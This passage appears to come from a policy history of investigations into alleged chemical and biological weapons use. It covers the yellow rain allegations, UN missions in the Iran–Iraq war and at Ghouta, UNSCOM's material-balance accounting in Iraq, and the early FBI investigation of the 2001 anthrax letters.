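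The early interviews were almost certain to produce reports of attacks. In 1979 an Army medical team let its Hmong interpreters select only refugees who said they had witnessed attacks. The questionnaire opened by asking how healthy the refugee had been before "this incident" and where he or she had been at the time, which presupposed an attack before the witness had described one. Many refugees also hoped for asylum in the West and could easily tell what the Americans wanted to hear.

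In November 1983 a joint team from the State and Defense Departments began re-interviewing earlier witnesses and looking for others who had been in the same places. One man had claimed to have seen gas attacks on a village "with his own eyes". When the team asked how he could have, since he had been fighting in distant jungle at the time, he said others had told him. An earlier interviewer had recorded one woman as a victim, but she denied ever experiencing a chemical attack. A resistance leader had lived for eight years on Phu Bia, the mountain around which most of the Laotian attacks had supposedly taken place, and he had seen no sign of any attack.

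The team also investigated 36 new reports of attacks between December 1983 and June 1984 and found no medical confirmation for any. Where its doctors could examine patients, they diagnosed conditions such as blast injuries and smoke inhalation. Haig's report had described a common pattern of symptoms that pointed to trichothecenes, but Robinson and colleagues found it in only five of 217 earlier interviews.

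Problems with dates also weakened the intelligence evidence. Haig had claimed that intelligence showed military activity at the time and place of every reported lethal attack. But three families who had lived ten metres apart gave dates for the same attack that differed by more than four months. The team explained that the Hmong dated events by season, so the exact dates in earlier interviews had probably come partly from the interviewers. Even if the dates had matched exactly, the intelligence would have confirmed only that there was fighting, which was common in these areas.

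In January 1981, before Haig used the Lao pilot's story, a US Air Force officer questioned the pilot again and thought it "very unlikely" that his rockets had carried chemical agents. Nobody ever recovered an authenticated chemical munition from Laos or Cambodia.

In November 1985 the joint team told Washington that the information on the Hmong was "too incomplete or implausible" to support conclusions. The government did not publish this, and the critics learned of it through freedom of information requests.

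Katz and Singer trust the earlier interviews more because by 1983 refugees knew that being a victim had advantages. That is a good reason for caution about new claims made after 1983, but it does not explain why people withdrew old ones, since the same incentive should have encouraged them to maintain their claims.

### What the UN experts could conclude

In December 1980 the UN General Assembly had voted, by 78 to 17 with 36 abstentions, to send experts to investigate. Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan would not let them in, so the group worked from Thailand and Pakistan. The Soviet Union suggested to the UN that American defoliation of Vietnam had spread elephant grass, on which toxic moulds then grew. Scientists thought this theory far-fetched, and it increased suspicion of Moscow.

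The experts' first report, in 1981, was inconclusive. Their final conclusions, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Report on UN Chemical Weapons (CW) Experts* (1982), show that they were working from across the border and could not collect soil or munitions from the alleged attack sites. They accepted that the toxins reported in blood were consistent with exposure, but could not tell whether the cause was an attack or natural. Thai officials invited them to two villages eight months after a yellow substance had appeared there.

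The experts managed one prompt medical check, of two Hmong refugees who said that yellow powder had fallen on them two weeks earlier. The refugees had a fungal skin infection that was at least three months old, and their blood contained no detectable trichothecenes.

The group could not say that the allegations "had been proven", but it also would not dismiss circumstantial evidence that someone had possibly used "some sort of toxic chemical substance" in some instances. Each side could cite this finding in its favor, and it was about as much as anyone could conclude without access.

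### What can still be said for the charge

The United States has never withdrawn the accusation. However, Robert Gates admitted at his 1991 confirmation hearings to head the CIA that the agency's claim about Afghanistan had been false. In 1994 three scientists at the Army's own chemical research centre called the affair "a prime example of how not to conduct an investigation".

Katz and Singer reexamined the case in 2007 using 8,529 pages of declassified documents and details of 766 alleged attacks. They sorted the evidence into 12 blocks, ranked each block for reliability, and scored how strongly it supported three explanations. On a scale of 0 to 10, support averaged 7.64 for deliberate attacks, 5.42 for natural causes and 3 for fabrication. They concluded that chemical or toxin attacks occurred in all three countries, but they could not identify the agent, the intent or the perpetrator.

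They describe their method openly, which makes its weaknesses easy to find. The averages left out the two blocks with the highest reliability scores because those blocks did not favour any one explanation. These blocks covered the conduct of the investigation and the sampling methods, where the worst failings were. The scoring also treated natural causes and mistaken reports as competing explanations, whereas the critics' explanation combines them, citing bees, disease, battle injuries and rumour.

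The method also repeats an error from the original case by counting many weak reports as one strong one. Haig's successor, Shultz (1982), wrote in *Chemical Warfare in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan* that the accounts, "taken together, form a coherent picture". Weak reports can add up to strong evidence only if they are independent. If each report doubles the odds that an attack took place, ten independent reports raise the odds about a thousandfold, while ten people repeating the same rumour only double them. At Sverdlovsk the gravestones, weather readings and livestock deaths came from separate sources. In the yellow rain case, the refugees supplied the interviews, most of the attack data, many of the reported symptoms and many of the samples.

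Some of Katz and Singer's points still hold. Bees explain the yellow spots but not the illness, the reports of other colours, or the quarter of alleged attacks that did not come from the air. Some samples that tested positive for T-2 contained no pollen. The most seriously injured could not have survived the walk to Thailand, so outside doctors never saw them. Meselson and Robinson themselves accept that riot-control agents were in use. Some attacks may therefore have involved a more harmful chemical, though nobody has shown that any did.

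Much less evidence remains for Haig's specific charge, that the Soviet Union supplied trichothecenes as weapons. Ken Alibek, the former deputy head of Biopreparat, said he could not imagine the Soviet Union making large amounts of mycotoxins without his knowledge. But he admitted that he did not know its chemical weapons programme or all of its biological one.

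## The Iran–Iraq war and Ghouta: investigations by the UN Secretary-General

The UN experts investigating yellow rain had to work from Thailand and Pakistan. The next UN team to investigate chemical attacks was able to visit the places where the bombs had fallen, because Iran, which had made the complaint, also controlled the territory.

On 3 November 1983, three years into its war with Iraq, Iran told the United Nations that Iraqi forces were using chemical weapons. Iraq opposed a separate inquiry and wanted the UN to address the war as a whole. By early 1984, doctors treating Iranian casualties in several countries had not ruled out chemical weapons as the cause. The Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, then sent four specialists to investigate on his own authority, citing "the moral responsibilities vested in his office".

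### Six days in Iran

The four specialists were a Swedish chemist, a Spanish army doctor, an Australian defence scientist and the Swiss colonel in charge of his country's defences against chemical weapons. Pérez de Cuéllar asked them whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Iran and, if so, which kinds and how widely. The United Nations published their findings in the *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984).

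On 14 March 1984, the day after they arrived, the specialists visited a stretch of desert that Iraqi aircraft had reportedly bombed the previous morning. One bomb had not exploded and was leaking. Iranian Revolutionary Guards opened it and drew off some liquid while the specialists watched. The specialists packed the samples themselves, and couriers took one each to defence laboratories in Sweden and Switzerland. The Swiss laboratory stored a third. Both laboratories identified mustard gas, a blistering agent that armies had used widely in the First World War. They also looked for mycotoxins, the poisons at the centre of the yellow rain dispute, and found none.

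Manuel Dominguez, the Spanish doctor, found 32 casualties with the burns and blisters that mustard gas causes. He also saw a technician with a burn on his forearm where a drop of liquid from an unexploded bomb had landed, which directly linked the liquid to the injuries.

The evidence for a second agent, the nerve agent tabun, was weaker. On 18 March, the day before the team left, Iranian officials asked it to examine liquid from another attack, which a Revolutionary Guard had reportedly collected from a leaking bomb. The specialists asked to see parts of the weapon, but the Iranians said there was no time to bring them. Both laboratories identified the liquid as tabun, and six patients from the same attack had symptoms of nerve agent poisoning. Those symptoms made the finding credible, but the specialists had to trust Iran about where the sample came from. Their conclusions nevertheless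 listed mustard gas and tabun with equal confidence.

The investigators did not name Iraq, because nobody had asked them who was responsible. They recorded the Guards' account of three Iraqi aircraft and copied the markings on the bombs, including Spanish instructions on the fuses, but did not discuss who had bought the bombs. Iraq seems the only plausible attacker, since the bombs were dropped on Iranian troops. Iraq, however, suggested in a letter to the UN that Iran might be "fabricating circumstances" to excuse its defeats.

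The Security Council met for ten minutes on 30 March to consider the report, according to the record of its *2524th Meeting* (1984). Its president read a statement that strongly condemned the use of chemical weapons and urged both countries to respect the Geneva Protocol. Because the report had not named the perpetrator, the Council could condemn the use of chemical weapons without blaming a government.

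### The finding against Iraq

In 1985 Dominguez examined Iranian soldiers in European hospitals and again found mustard gas injuries, as *Medical expert reports use of chemical weapons in Iran-Iraq war* records. He did not need access to the battlefield, but he had to rely on the soldiers' accounts of how the attacks had happened. The UN Security Council (1985) declared itself "appalled" but still did not name Iraq.

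The next team visited Iran from 26 February to 3 March 1986 and agreed unanimously that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons "on many occasions", according to *Iraqi use of chemical weapons 'on many occasions' asserted by specialists*. The team found mostly mustard gas, with some nerve agent, and judged that the attacks were more intense than before.

This time the Council repeated the attribution, and the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1986) strongly condemned Iraq's "continued use of chemical weapons". But it imposed no penalty. It also condemned "the prolongation of the conflict", which implicitly criticized Iran, since the same statement noted that Iraq was willing to stop fighting. Iraq's foreign minister dismissed chemical weapons as one of several "secondary issues".

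The Permanent Mission of Iran to the United Nations' *Letter dated 30 July 2002* (2002) quotes that reply and goes through the UN's wartime investigations one by one. Iran was not a neutral source, but the letter is useful because it quotes the UN reports at length.

In 1987, investigators found fragments near the Iranian city of Khorramshahr from bombs similar to those used in 1984 and 1986, according to Fenix Insight. In Iraq, they found soil containing mustard gas and soldiers injured by mustard gas and another agent, phosgene, but no bomb fragments or craters that showed how the soldiers had been exposed. The team named Iraq as the user of chemical weapons in Iran, but did not say who had caused the injuries in Iraq, because the soldiers might have been hit by Iranian weapons or by their own. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1987) made the same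 distinction.

The worst attack of the war received one of the most limited investigations. In March 1988, chemical bombs fell on Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian forces had just captured. Iran reported about 5,000 dead and asked for a UN mission. Pérez de Cuéllar sent a single doctor, who examined patients in Iran and confirmed that chemical weapons had injured them. Many were civilians. The mission included no weapons specialist, and medical examinations alone could not identify the attacker. Iran blamed "political expediency" in the Security Council for the mission's size. Foreign journalists whom Iran took to the town collected more evidence about who was responsible than the UN did, including survivors' accounts of an Iraqi aircraft.

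In May 1988 the Council adopted resolution 612, in which it condemned the use of chemical weapons without blaming Iraq and said it expected "both sides" to refrain from using them. Two months later, UN investigators reported that attacks on Iranian forces had become more intense and more frequent. Iraq also accused Iran of chemical attacks that summer, and a team went to see its evidence. Iraq showed the team nine lightly injured patients and some rusty grenades. Laboratory tests on liquid from one grenade did not confirm any chemical agent.

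In resolution 620, adopted on 26 August 1988, the Council again condemned the use of chemical weapons but still did not name Iraq as the user. A ceasefire had ended the fighting six days earlier. Iraq had continued its attacks for more than two years after UN experts first named it, and the Council had imposed no penalty.

### How the mechanism works

The UN turned these improvised missions into a lasting procedure, known as the Secretary-General's Mechanism. In November 1987, General Assembly resolution 42/37 C authorised the Secretary-General to investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks reported by any member state. The Security Council endorsed that authority in resolution 620, and the Assembly approved detailed guidelines in 1990.

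Any member state can ask for an investigation, whether or not it was the victim. According to the Frankfurt peace research institute PRIF (2026), the state must offer sufficiently convincing evidence that an attack may have taken place. The Secretary-General then decides alone, so no permanent member of the Security Council can veto the investigation. UNODA's *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* explains that there is no permanent team of investigators. Governments nominate experts and laboratories to a roster, and the Secretary-General draws on it when a case comes up.

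The Secretary-General cannot, however, force a state to admit investigators. Iraq refused to admit the teams of 1984 and 1986, and they could work only because Iran wanted them there. A government that attacks its own people on its own territory can keep investigators out unless the Security Council is willing to put pressure on it.

The mechanism also covers only the use of weapons. If the Sverdlovsk leak happened today, the Secretary-General would have no clear authority under the mechanism to investigate, because nobody would have used the spores as a weapon.

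The OPCW has taken over much of the work of investigating chemical attacks. The Secretary-General's role matters most where a state has not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and even there the OPCW can supply inspectors and laboratories. There is no equivalent organisation for biological weapons, and PRIF describes the Secretary-General's mechanism as the only international means of investigating their alleged use.

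The Secretary-General's Mechanism is modest for such a large task. As of July 2026, its roster had 649 qualified experts, 139 expert consultants and 102 laboratories, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026), a newsletter signed by a team of five. Many of those experts have never worked together. A basic training course in Johannesburg that month took 16 of them and was only the seventh since 2022. A few governments, mainly Canada and Britain, fund most of the training through voluntary contributions. UNODA planned a pilot simulation exercise in Italy for the week ending 4 December.

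The laboratories also vary more than those in the OPCW's designated network. Governments nominate them, and some countries offer exercises in which the laboratories can compare results. Germany's Robert Koch Institute ran a workshop for one network of these laboratories in May. Results may need to be reliable enough to serve as evidence in court years after a mission, as the Swiss Spiez Laboratory's *10th UNSGM Designated Laboratories Workshop 2025* (2025) warned.

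Investigators of a suspected biological attack would also have to start by asking whether the outbreak was natural, a question that rarely arises after a gas attack. The Iran–Iraq missions and the 2013 mission to Syria all investigated alleged chemical attacks, so their success is limited evidence that the mechanism could handle a disease outbreak.

### A team already in Damascus

In March 2013 Syria asked the Secretary-General to investigate a chemical attack at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, which it blamed on rebels. France and Britain then reported other attacks. A team led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström arrived in Damascus on 18 August.

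Three days later, in the early hours of 21 August, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs around the capital. The United States put the death toll at more than 1,400, while other estimates were as low as just over 300. The Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, told Sellström's team to investigate Ghouta before its other cases.

The team was a short drive away but had to cross a front line. The government and the rebels agreed to stop fighting for five hours a day from 26 to 29 August. A local rebel commander took responsibility for the team's safety. On the first day a sniper fired on its convoy, but the team still spent two hours in Moadamiyah, west of the city. On 28 and 29 August it spent five and a half hours in Zamalka and Ein Tarma, to the east.

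Those seven and a half hours produced far better evidence than the yellow rain investigators had gathered in years. According to the United Nations (2013), local doctors used the team's checklist to find 80 survivors, and the team chose 36 of them to examine and took blood from 34. One OPCW-designated laboratory found signs of sarin exposure in 29 of the blood samples and a second found them in 31. The laboratories disagreed about only two people. These results confirm exposure, but they cannot be used to estimate how many people in Ghouta were exposed, because the team had looked for the most severely affected survivors.

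The team also took 30 samples of soil, metal, fabric and other material. An inspector held the samples or kept them under seal until they reached the OPCW's laboratory staff at Rotterdam airport, where Syrian representatives watched the handover. Both laboratories found the blank samples free of sarin, as they should have been.

The samples gave stronger evidence of sarin in the eastern suburbs than in Moadamiyah. In the eastern suburbs, one laboratory found sarin in all 17 samples and the other found it in ten. In Moadamiyah, neither laboratory found sarin in any of the 13 samples, although a few contained chemicals associated with it. One likely reason is that the inspectors never found the warhead there, while in the east they could take wipe samples from the inside of one. The case for sarin in Moadamiyah therefore depended mainly on blood tests. One laboratory found signs of exposure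 in 14 of the 15 people tested there, and the other in all 15.

Sellström's team concluded that it had "clear and convincing evidence" of rockets containing sarin, a higher standard than the reasonable grounds that later investigators in Syria used. It also reported that many people had walked through the sites and that some arrived during the visit carrying pieces of suspected munitions, so evidence was being moved and "possibly manipulated".

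In its report, the team did not identify who had fired the rockets, because attribution was outside its mandate, as it was for every chemical weapons team in Syria until the Joint Investigative Mechanism of 2015. Syria might never have consented to a mission with the power to assign blame. But without a finding on responsibility, governments could interpret the same evidence in opposite ways. The United States, Britain and France said the report proved that President Bashar al-Assad's forces were responsible, according to The Moscow Times (2013), while Russia blamed the rebels and called the findings biased.

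The main political response began before the report came out on 16 September. The United States had threatened air strikes, and Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention two days earlier under an American and Russian plan to destroy its stockpile. The team then returned to its other cases and reported in December. By Becker-Jakob's count, the team confirmed chemical weapons use or thought it highly likely in four of the seven alleged attacks it examined, including Ghouta.

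### From two bearings to a launch site

Although the team could not name an attacker, an appendix to its report gave the directions from which two of the rockets had come. In Moadamiyah, the inspectors drew a line from a crater back through a hole the rocket had torn in a screen of plants. The line pointed north-east, at 35 degrees. In Ein Tarma, a rocket had stuck in soft earth without bending, and its tail pointed west-north-west, at 285 degrees. Three other impact sites gave no usable direction.

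Human Rights Watch (2013) extended both lines on a map the day after the report appeared. They crossed at a base of the Republican Guard's 104th Brigade, on the northern side of Damascus. The base was about 9.5 kilometres from the Moadamiyah site, just inside the 9.8-kilometre range of the rocket type found there. It was 9.6 kilometres from Ein Tarma, but nobody knew the range of the larger rocket that had landed there. Human Rights Watch called the result "highly suggestive" but not conclusive. Its emergencies director, Peter Bouckaert, went further in the Portland Press Herald, calling the result "clear and convincing evidence" if the UN's calculations were right.

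The method was weaker than it looked on the map. Two lines on a map will often cross somewhere, so the crossing identifies a launch site only if both rockets came from the same place, which the map was supposed to show. Human Rights Watch also counted a third bearing, of 34 degrees, which does not appear in the UN report. It is the reverse of 214 degrees, the direction from one Moadamiyah impact site to another, and not a measured flight path. Even a one-degree error in a bearing shifts the line by about 165 metres at 9.5 kilometres, and the Moadamiyah rocket appears to have clipped a building before landing, which could have changed its direction.

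Later estimates of the larger rocket's range contradicted the calculation. Theodore Postol, a weapons scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Richard Lloyd, an analyst at a military contractor, studied photographs and videos of the rocket's remains. They concluded that it combined a common artillery rocket motor with a heavy, blunt warhead and could fly about three kilometres at most (Chivers, 2014, *New Study Refines View of Sarin Attack in Syria*). In January 2014 they lowered the figure to two kilometres (Transcend Media Service, *New Analysis of Rocket Used In Syria Chemical Attack Undercuts U.S. Claims*). Either range would rule out the brigade's base as the source of the Ein Tarma rocket.

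Postol argued that this estimate contradicted the impression the White House had given that the rockets came from the heart of government territory, but the estimate did not clear the government. Chivers noted many army positions north-west of the impact sites, and Eliot Higgins, a blogger who tracked weapons in videos from the war, replied that any range above 2.5 kilometres would reach an area full of government activity. His argument is weaker if the range was only two kilometres. But Lloyd and Postol had not handled a rocket or seen the motor they assumed it used, so their estimate was also uncertain. They also accepted that the smaller rockets fired at the south-western suburbs could have come from government territory.

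More direct evidence about the weapon came after Assad's fall. In May 2026, OPCW inspectors working with Syria's new government found undeclared chemical munitions from his time in power, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *10164th Meeting (AM)*. Because nobody had seen that type before the civil war, it had been possible to argue that rebels built it. The discovery makes that theory much harder to defend. Neither the discovery nor the two bearings identify the unit that fired on Ghouta, but military records could. The new government has also given the OPCW more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*.

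## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: finding a programme through missing materials

The Gulf War of 1991 led to UN inspectors getting powers that no arms control treaty had given anyone. After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council set the ceasefire terms in resolution 687 on 3 April. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Sanctions, including an oil embargo, would stay in place until it did. Iraq had lost the war and badly needed to sell oil, so it accepted.

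The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with the chemical, biological and missile programmes. Its inspectors could go to any site without warning, demand records, interview staff and order the destruction of weapons and factories. They had helicopters and a U-2 spy plane. By October 1995 they were monitoring 79 sites for biological work alone, including breweries and dairies.

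The burden of proof was also unusual. Iraq had to declare everything it had, and UNSCOM had to verify the declaration but did not have to prove that Iraq was hiding something.

Iraq denied ever having had biological weapons and admitted only to a small research programme with ten staff. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its weapons, although the resolution required international supervision. It then claimed to have destroyed the records too. This made it very hard for inspectors to establish what weapons Iraq had once had, and later for Iraq to show that they were gone.

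### Adding up what Iraq had bought

UNSCOM's main method was the material balance, a comparison of what a state acquired with what it can show it used, destroyed or still holds. The missile programme shows how this works when the records are good. Türk and van Walsum (1999), in *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands*, circulated UNSCOM's figures to the Security Council. Iraq had imported 819 long-range missiles from one supplier, which gave inspectors the serial numbers of engines and other parts. Iraq said it had used eight before 1980, 516 in the war with Iran, 69 in tests and 93 in the Gulf War. UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48, and Iraq had secretly destroyed the other 85. Inspectors dug up the remains and identified engines from 83 of them, so they could account for 817 of the 819 missiles.

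The method works best for things inspectors can count, such as missiles or AI chips. Bacteria are much harder to count, because a laboratory can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample. UNSCOM therefore looked at growth medium, the nutrient material that bacteria grow in. Hospitals use it to diagnose infections, so buying it is legal, but a weapons programme needs far more than a hospital does.

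UNSCOM first tried to calculate a material balance for growth medium in autumn 1994, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Iraq's own records were poor, so the inspectors asked the governments of its former suppliers for information. Outsiders could not easily check the answers. When a British MP asked in April 1995 which western companies had sold Iraq materials for biological weapons, a minister replied that the government did not comment in detail on such information (Hansard 1995).

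UNSCOM published its calculation that month in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). In 1988 an Iraqi import agency had bought nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium, supposedly for hospitals. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so they would have used a tonne at most in the four or five years for which the manufacturers guaranteed the material.

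Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage. The other 17 tonnes were missing.

Iraq said that the purchase had been a one-off mistake and that it had sent the missing 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War. None had gone to Baghdad or other places without riots, and nobody had sent replacements to the damaged hospitals, although plenty remained in storage. The growth medium also came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, whereas hospitals normally buy packs of a kilogram or less because it spoils quickly once opened. Evidence of further bulk purchases in 1989 and 1990 was hard to reconcile with a one-off mistake. The documents Iraq produced to show deliveries to the health ministry turned out to have been "recreated".

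UNSCOM had evidence beyond the missing material. Iraq said that a secretive plant called Al Hakam made animal feed, but its design included costly safety features that such a plant would not need. Iraq had also falsified a certificate stating where it would install equipment bought for the plant. UNSCOM concluded that there was "a high risk" that Iraq had bought the materials, and used some of them, to produce biological weapons agents. This wording was careful, since the calculation had ruled out Iraq's hospital explanation but had not shown what Iraq had made.

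### The admission and the chicken farm

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme and had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, but it still denied putting them into weapons. According to the October *Note by the Secretary-General* (United Nations, 1995), Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had offered in May to address the biological question if UNSCOM closed the missile and chemical files and the prospects for lifting sanctions looked good. The calculation had made it untenable to deny the programme, but Iraq also hoped to gain something by admitting it.

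The inspectors suspected that the new account was also false, because Iraq seemed to have adjusted its figures for production and growth medium to account for the missing tonnes. Later in July, Iraq threatened to end all cooperation if the Council made no progress on sanctions by 31 August.

On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, left Baghdad for Jordan. Iraq dropped its ultimatum within a week and invited the inspectors back. It blamed Kamel for hiding information without the leadership's knowledge. On 17 August it admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents just before the Gulf War. Three days later, an Iraqi general directed the head of UNSCOM to a farm that he said had belonged to Kamel. A locked chicken house there contained boxes of documents, more than half a million pages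 in all, mostly about the nuclear programme.

Kamel's defection therefore revealed far more than the material balance had, but the balance had already exposed the programme in the one field where UNSCOM had refused to accept Iraq's story. *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities* records that in June UNSCOM had reported that the remaining uncertainties about missiles and chemical weapons did not suggest concealment. The new documents showed that Iraq had produced the nerve agent VX on an industrial scale, after claiming to have made only laboratory quantities. Iraq had also overstated how many missiles it destroyed in 1991, to hide that it was building its own engines. UNSCOM later acknowledged that its positive conclusions had generally relied on Iraq's declarations, and a material balance can add up and still be wrong if the accused state supplies the figures.

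### Inspectors and spies

UNSCOM depended heavily on governments, which lent it experts and aircraft and gave it intelligence. This help also gave those governments access to Iraq. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM as cover for spying on Iraq. According to The Washington Post, American agents had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to intercept Iraqi military communications.

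Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and now it had a real case to cite. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, after struggling for access for months. The revelations therefore did not cause the breakdown, but they made it much harder to send UNSCOM back, and it never returned. In December 1999 the Council replaced it with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose staff were UN employees rather than experts on loan from governments. Iraq kept UNMOVIC out until November 2002, so there were no inspections for almost four years.

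The suspicion outlasted UNSCOM. In *The Security Council, 27 January 2003*, Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, complained that Iraq was still publicly accusing inspectors of asking questions for intelligence purposes (Blix, 2003). Blix still wanted to use some intelligence. One tip had led his inspectors to a private house containing documents on uranium enrichment, while others had led to sites with nothing illegal. He let inspectors use secret information to decide where to look, but they could report only evidence that they could examine themselves and present publicly.

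### From missing to existing

By early 2003 the United States was preparing to invade Iraq, and its argument for war included the old gaps in Iraq's accounts. The White House pointed out that Iraq had failed to account for enough growth medium to make 26,000 litres of anthrax, three times the amount it had declared. That figure was an estimate of what Iraq could have made before 1991 if it had used all the missing medium for anthrax, and was not evidence that Iraq had any in 2003.

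Three claims were being confused: that material was unaccounted for, that Iraq had committed a violation, and that it still had a stockpile. To show that material is unaccounted for, an inspector needs only two figures that do not match. To show secret production, the inspector must also rule out innocent explanations, as UNSCOM largely did in 1995. To show that the weapons still exist, the inspector needs evidence about what happened to them afterwards, because the state may have used or destroyed them, or they may have decayed. UNMOVIC thought that any botulinum toxin left from 1991 would no longer be active.

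Iraq's failure to give a full account itself violated resolution 687. Governments could therefore truthfully say that Iraq was breaking its obligations, whether or not it had any weapons left.

Blix tried to distinguish between material that was unaccounted for and material that existed. His *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* reported that more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites had found only a small number of empty chemical munitions. One Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. The figure came from air force records showing that Iraq had dropped 6,500 fewer chemical bombs on Iran than it had declared. "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", Blix told the Council about the 1,000 tonnes, though he did not exclude the possibility.

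His own organisation, UNMOVIC, was less careful about anthrax. According to its working document of 6 March 2003, *Unresolved Disarmament Issues*, Iraq had probably made about 7,000 litres more than it admitted, and had moved large amounts away from Al Hakam during the Gulf War. Iraq claimed to have destroyed everything at Al Hakam in July and August 1991. UNMOVIC thought this highly unlikely, because UN inspectors could have arrived at any moment. It concluded that there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had not been destroyed and might still exist. But Iraq might have lied about the location and still destroyed the anthrax somewhere else.

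Accounting for growth medium could no longer show whether Iraq had made extra anthrax. UNMOVIC now put total imports at about 43 tonnes and could match them with known uses, stocks and losses to within a few percent, whereas 17 of 39 tonnes had previously been missing. But a few percent of 43 tonnes can be more than a tonne, and UNMOVIC calculated that the amount of one key ingredient the extra anthrax would have needed fell within the margin of error. It advised against pressing Iraq further on that ingredient, since better figures were unlikely. The method could expose a large secret programme, but it could not prove that nothing was left.

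UNMOVIC had grouped its open questions into 29 "clusters", each with a list of steps that Iraq could take to resolve it. On 7 March 2003, Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, told the Council that inspectors had found no evidence of the mobile or underground weapons facilities described by intelligence agencies, and estimated that resolving the main remaining issues would take months. On 11 March, the White House's *Global Message* (2003) presented UNMOVIC's clusters as part of the case against Iraq. The Congressional Research Service (2003) reported that Council members broadly agreed that Iraq had not cooperated fully but disagreed about whether to continue inspections or go to war. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began the next day.

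### What the invaders found

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country after the invasion and published its findings in 2004. It concluded that Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons capability had been "essentially destroyed in 1991", although Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild it once sanctions ended. Its *Biological Warfare* volume found no direct evidence of plans for a new biological weapons programme after 1996, when the UN supervised the destruction of Al Hakam. It found no mobile weapons laboratories either. Two captured trailers that had looked suspicious were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

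Even with Iraq under coalition control, the Iraq Survey Group could not account for all of the country's biological weapons. Iraq had by then declared 157 biological bombs. The group judged that Iraq had destroyed at least 132, leaving up to 25 unaccounted for. It thought Iraq had probably destroyed its bulk biological agents too, but could not fully document this. Since investigators with free access to the sites and many of the scientists could not account for everything, Iraq's failure to do so in 2003 was weak evidence that it still had weapons.

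The inspectors had nevertheless been right to distrust Iraq's account. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had probably failed to declare thousands of litres of anthrax made before 1992. Iraq had also concealed several places where it had stored biological agents, and one where it had destroyed them. Iraqi officials repeated the false account throughout the UN inspections, and those involved admitted the truth only several months after the war.

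## The anthrax letters, 2001: tracing a weapon to its source in the laboratory

In October 2001 the FBI had a weapon, anthrax spores in an envelope, but did not know who had sent it. UN inspectors in Iraq had known which government they were investigating and had to work out what it had made.

Letters to the NBC newsreader Tom Brokaw and the New York Post were postmarked 18 September, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington. Letters to two senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy, followed on 9 October. Another probably went to a publishing company in Florida, where the first victim worked, but nobody found it. At least 22 people caught anthrax and five died, two of them postal workers at the same Washington sorting office. The notes inside praised Allah and threatened America, so al-Qaeda was an obvious suspect.

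Scientists soon identified the bacteria as the Ames strain, which suggested that they came from a laboratory, because the strain has been found in nature only once, in a dead cow in Texas in 1981. The US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, USAMRIID, received it that year and later shared it with other researchers. The FBI had no complete list of who held the strain, so it compiled one from transfer records, inventories, interviews and scientific papers. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), 15 American and three foreign laboratories had it. Identifying the strain had greatly narrowed the search, but hundreds of people could still have taken some.

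Investigators swabbed 621 mailboxes and found heavy contamination in one, opposite Princeton University in New Jersey. The search took nearly a year and identified where the letters had been mailed, but not who had mailed them.

### The wrong scientist

In August 2002 it became widely known that the FBI was investigating Steven Hatfill, who had worked at USAMRIID from 1997 to 1999. Eight people had named him to the FBI in the first four months. He had boasted to colleagues that he knew how to turn anthrax into a weapon, and his training presentations included an attack by letter. He had also refilled a prescription for Cipro, an antibiotic used against anthrax, two days before each mailing. In a pond associated with him, searchers found a plastic container that someone might have adapted for filling the envelopes.

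All of this had an innocent explanation. Hatfill was treating a persistent sinus and bronchial infection, people in biodefence often used such scenarios for training, and nothing connected him to the container. The FBI finally excluded him after tracing the spores to a flask in an area of USAMRIID he had never been able to enter.

Investigators made preliminary checks on 1,040 people. In a group that large, a few will look guilty by coincidence, especially if their jobs involve thinking about anthrax attacks. The FBI also cleared the 18 other people the Department of Justice lists as having drawn suspicion. One was a scientist with a possible financial motive who had travelled to New Jersey around the time of the mailings.

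### Four rare variants

The evidence that cleared Hatfill began with a technician who grew spores from the letters and noticed that a few colonies differed from the rest in colour and texture. Geneticists traced the differences to mutations, which gave the FBI something more specific to look for than the Ames strain. Many laboratories held that strain, but perhaps only one stock contained the same mixture of mutants.

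Microbial forensics, laboratory testing to trace a microbe used in a crime, barely existed at the time. Contractors had to invent a test for each mutation. They screened for four mutations, labelled A1, A3, D and E, and did not finish until 2007.

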